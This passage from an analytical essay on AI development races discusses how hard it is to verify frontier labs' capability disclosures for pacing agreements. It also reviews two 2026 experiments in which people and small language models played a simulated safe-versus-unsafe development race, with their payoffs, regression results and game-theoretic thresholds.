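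OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who wrote the piece with the company, want safeguards in place before each increase in AI's intelligence.

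States may see the same figures and disagree about what they mean. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and may have applied two years of ordinary research at once. Under a pacing agreement, a similar acceleration could suggest a breach, but could be a false alarm if gw's explanation applied.

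OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code, so rivals can't check the figures or compare them directly with results on other texts. The lysine and citric acid cartels had similar trouble checking members' reported sales and turned to auditors.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results. According to the summary of Anthropic's objections in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find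 better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure equivalent to perplexity, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, so a company could respect the limit and still accelerate.

Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Anthropic's strongest released model, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders saw these results a few weeks to about four months after the dates on the charts, and only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

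Computing power may be a weaker signal than treaty designers had hoped. Anthropic disclosed that outsiders tend to overestimate how much its models need, and that it trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that this undermines agreements such as Plan A, which assume that inspectors can monitor every cluster large enough to matter. A commenter points out that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the most powerful ones may have needed more.

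If inspectors have to search for smaller training runs, each discovery will cost more. In Gan's example, raising the cost of monitoring by about three quarters is enough to prevent an agreement from starting. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work inside laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine research projects. Their work would depend less on the size of a training run, but they would have the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman found governments most reluctant to grant.

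## How people and language models behave in simulated races

The models of AI races described so far assume that rivals work out what is best for them. In two studies from the summer of 2026, people and language models instead played a simple AI race.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by one step, an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a small income, with the row player's share first:

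| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Play unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The company with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

Unsafe choices exposed a winner to a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had been unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% chance of a setback. A company that finished behind faced no such risk.

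In a single round, both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma. The risk of a setback can make the whole race a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who are always safe can expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe would each get 68 without that risk, but can expect 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. In the 10% group, always being unsafe was slightly better for both players.

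Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their choices in a separate gamble would predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in a regression that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and the links within pairs.

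### Copying a rival and falling behind

The study's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the registered predictions had failed. The table shows how several features of the race predict an unsafe choice. Positive numbers mean unsafe choices are more likely, and standard errors are in brackets.

| | Simple model | Model with interactions | Preregistered model |
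|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last choice was unsafe | 0.83 (0.12) | 0.61 (0.19) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.07 (0.07) | −0.30 (0.15) | −0.29 (0.15) |
| Own last choice was unsafe | 0.01 (0.13) | −0.19 (0.19) | −0.62 (0.15) |
| Own first choice was unsafe | 0.21 (0.12) | 0.22 (0.12) | Not included |

In the simple model, a rival's unsafe choice multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by 2.3 (95% CI 1.8 to 2.9). This is the strongest result in the study, but it doesn't prove that people copied each other, because partners share a history and each choice depends on all the earlier ones. The preregistered model gives each pair its own baseline, which absorbs part of any similarity between partners. Its estimate is much smaller and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

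The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simple model, position has no clear effect. The other two models let the effect of position depend on what the players just did, and their estimates of about −0.3 apply only after both players have played safe. Each step behind then raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but the confidence interval in the model with interactions runs from almost nothing to 80%. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate changes sign, so players who were ahead were if anything more likely to be unsafe again.

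### Which strategies spread by imitation

Fernández Domingos and Han interpreted these choices using evolutionary game theory, which assumes that players imitate strategies that earn more than their own. Their model builds on one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020).

In the older model, two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. An unsafe developer is *s* times as fast but loses everything with probability *p*. If the race is short, only the final prize B matters. Measured per round, two safe developers get B/2 each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)sB/2 each because they finish sooner. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets (1 − p)sB, and the safe one gets nothing.

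Safe development is better for both if p exceeds 1 − 1/s. It is risk dominant, and tends to spread by imitation, only if

1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, imitation leads to unsafe development, even though both developers would do better if both were safe. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize. Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety below 33% would reduce welfare, but they count only the developers' earnings as welfare.

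The older model also includes tit-for-tat. In a short race, it does not change the thresholds, because an unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and wins before retaliation can hurt it. In a very long race, income from each round matters more than the prize. With the experiment's round payoffs, tit-for-tat is then risk dominant over always playing unsafe when p exceeds 25%, while always playing safe is risk dominant only when p exceeds 64%.

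Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival, because many participants had behaved this way. Against a player who always plays safe, this strategy gains half a step in the first round and then plays safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, it wins the prize with a 6.7% chance of a setback. Unconditional safety is therefore never an equilibrium in their model.

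At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, players are unsafe from start to finish in every equilibrium. At 90%, tit-for-tat is the only symmetric equilibrium, partly because it does better than constant unsafe play against a rival who is always unsafe. A tit-for-tat player stays half a step behind this rival, losing the prize but avoiding the risk, and earns 16.6 units on average. A player who is unsafe from the start ties and can expect only 6.8. Under the same payoffs, constant unsafe play stops being an equilibrium once the maximum risk exceeds about 76%.

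With strong imitation, the model predicts that unsafe play nearly disappears at 90%, which did not happen in the experiment. In the best-fitting version, imitation is so weak that a player copies a strategy earning 50 units more with a probability of 62%, compared with 50% for one that earns the same. That version reproduces the small differences between the groups, but mostly by treating people's choices as noise.

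### Language models in the same race

Direct comparisons of people and language models in competitive games are rare. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found 15 studies that compared the two in strategic games, but none covered either of two standard types of contest in which every player pays for their effort and only one wins.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) put seven language models into Fernández Domingos and Han's race, with 60 players per model. Most of the models are small or fast versions of their makers' systems, although the paper's title uses the term "frontier models". Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini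 models.

A model can match the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into 11 common patterns, and people appeared in all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's players fell into three. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's players fit none of the patterns.

The models also responded differently to risk. The table shows how often they chose unsafe at each maximum risk. The human figures exclude the first round, and each model figure comes from only ten races.

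| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in almost every round when the risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. It played unsafe in 33% of rounds on average, which implies that it mostly played safe at 60% too. At each level of risk, it therefore chose whichever of the two simplest joint plans, always safe or always unsafe, gave both players the higher payoff. But it was playing against another copy of itself, so we can't tell whether it would play safe against a different model that played unsafe.

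Pham and colleagues then tested which of five features of the race best predicted each population's next choice. For people, it was the rival's last choice, which made up 48% of the features' total weight. It made up 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. Even for people, the features predicted choices only a little better than guessing.

The experiments with three to five players covered only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of group size, because the payoffs also change with the number of players. Under the study's formula, when everyone plays safe in a round, each player gains 0.33 units in a group of three but loses 0.2 units in a group of five.

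In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it led or shared the lead and 33% of the time when it was last, which resembles the human pattern after mutual safe play. When the prompt described the company's head as fond of risk, the order reversed, with unsafe choices 63% of the time for leaders and 50% for those in last place. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

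Such descriptions also had a large effect in the two-player race. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitude to risk, measured by the gamble before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model outside that group. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models may do much better, but without the same test we can't separate differences in strategy from differences in understanding.

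### How far the results carry over to real races

In these games, a setback ruins only the company that suffers it, and a company can avoid the danger altogether by falling behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, a disaster ruins every firm. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a shared disaster.

Han and colleagues examined shared risk in their older model by letting an unsafe player's setback wipe out a safe rival's earnings too. The thresholds for a short race did not change, since a safe player who loses the prize has little left to lose. In a very long race, tit-for-tat became risk dominant at a risk of 50% instead of 25%, because playing safe no longer protected a player from an unsafe rival.

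Players also saw their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, without delay or error. The finding that people tend to follow a rival's unsafe choice depends on their having this information. AI companies and governments often have to guess what their rivals are doing. Neither study shows whether people who have to guess would give a rival the benefit of the doubt, as many did in the experiments with noisy signals, or assume the worst.

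Neither study tested the effect of patience, since the rule for ending the race was the same in every group. Each person also played only one race. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, the chance of another round had a much smaller effect on people's first game than on later ones, so a test of patience would probably need participants to play several races.

The stakes were small too. A participant could earn a bonus of at most £5, and the language models had nothing to lose. People who risk a company or a country's security may be more careful, or more afraid of losing.

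The players could not talk to each other or make agreements. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the effect of communication in a different game. Language models chose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. When two models did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. The share fell to 42.5% when they could exchange messages and rose to 100% when they knew which round was the last.
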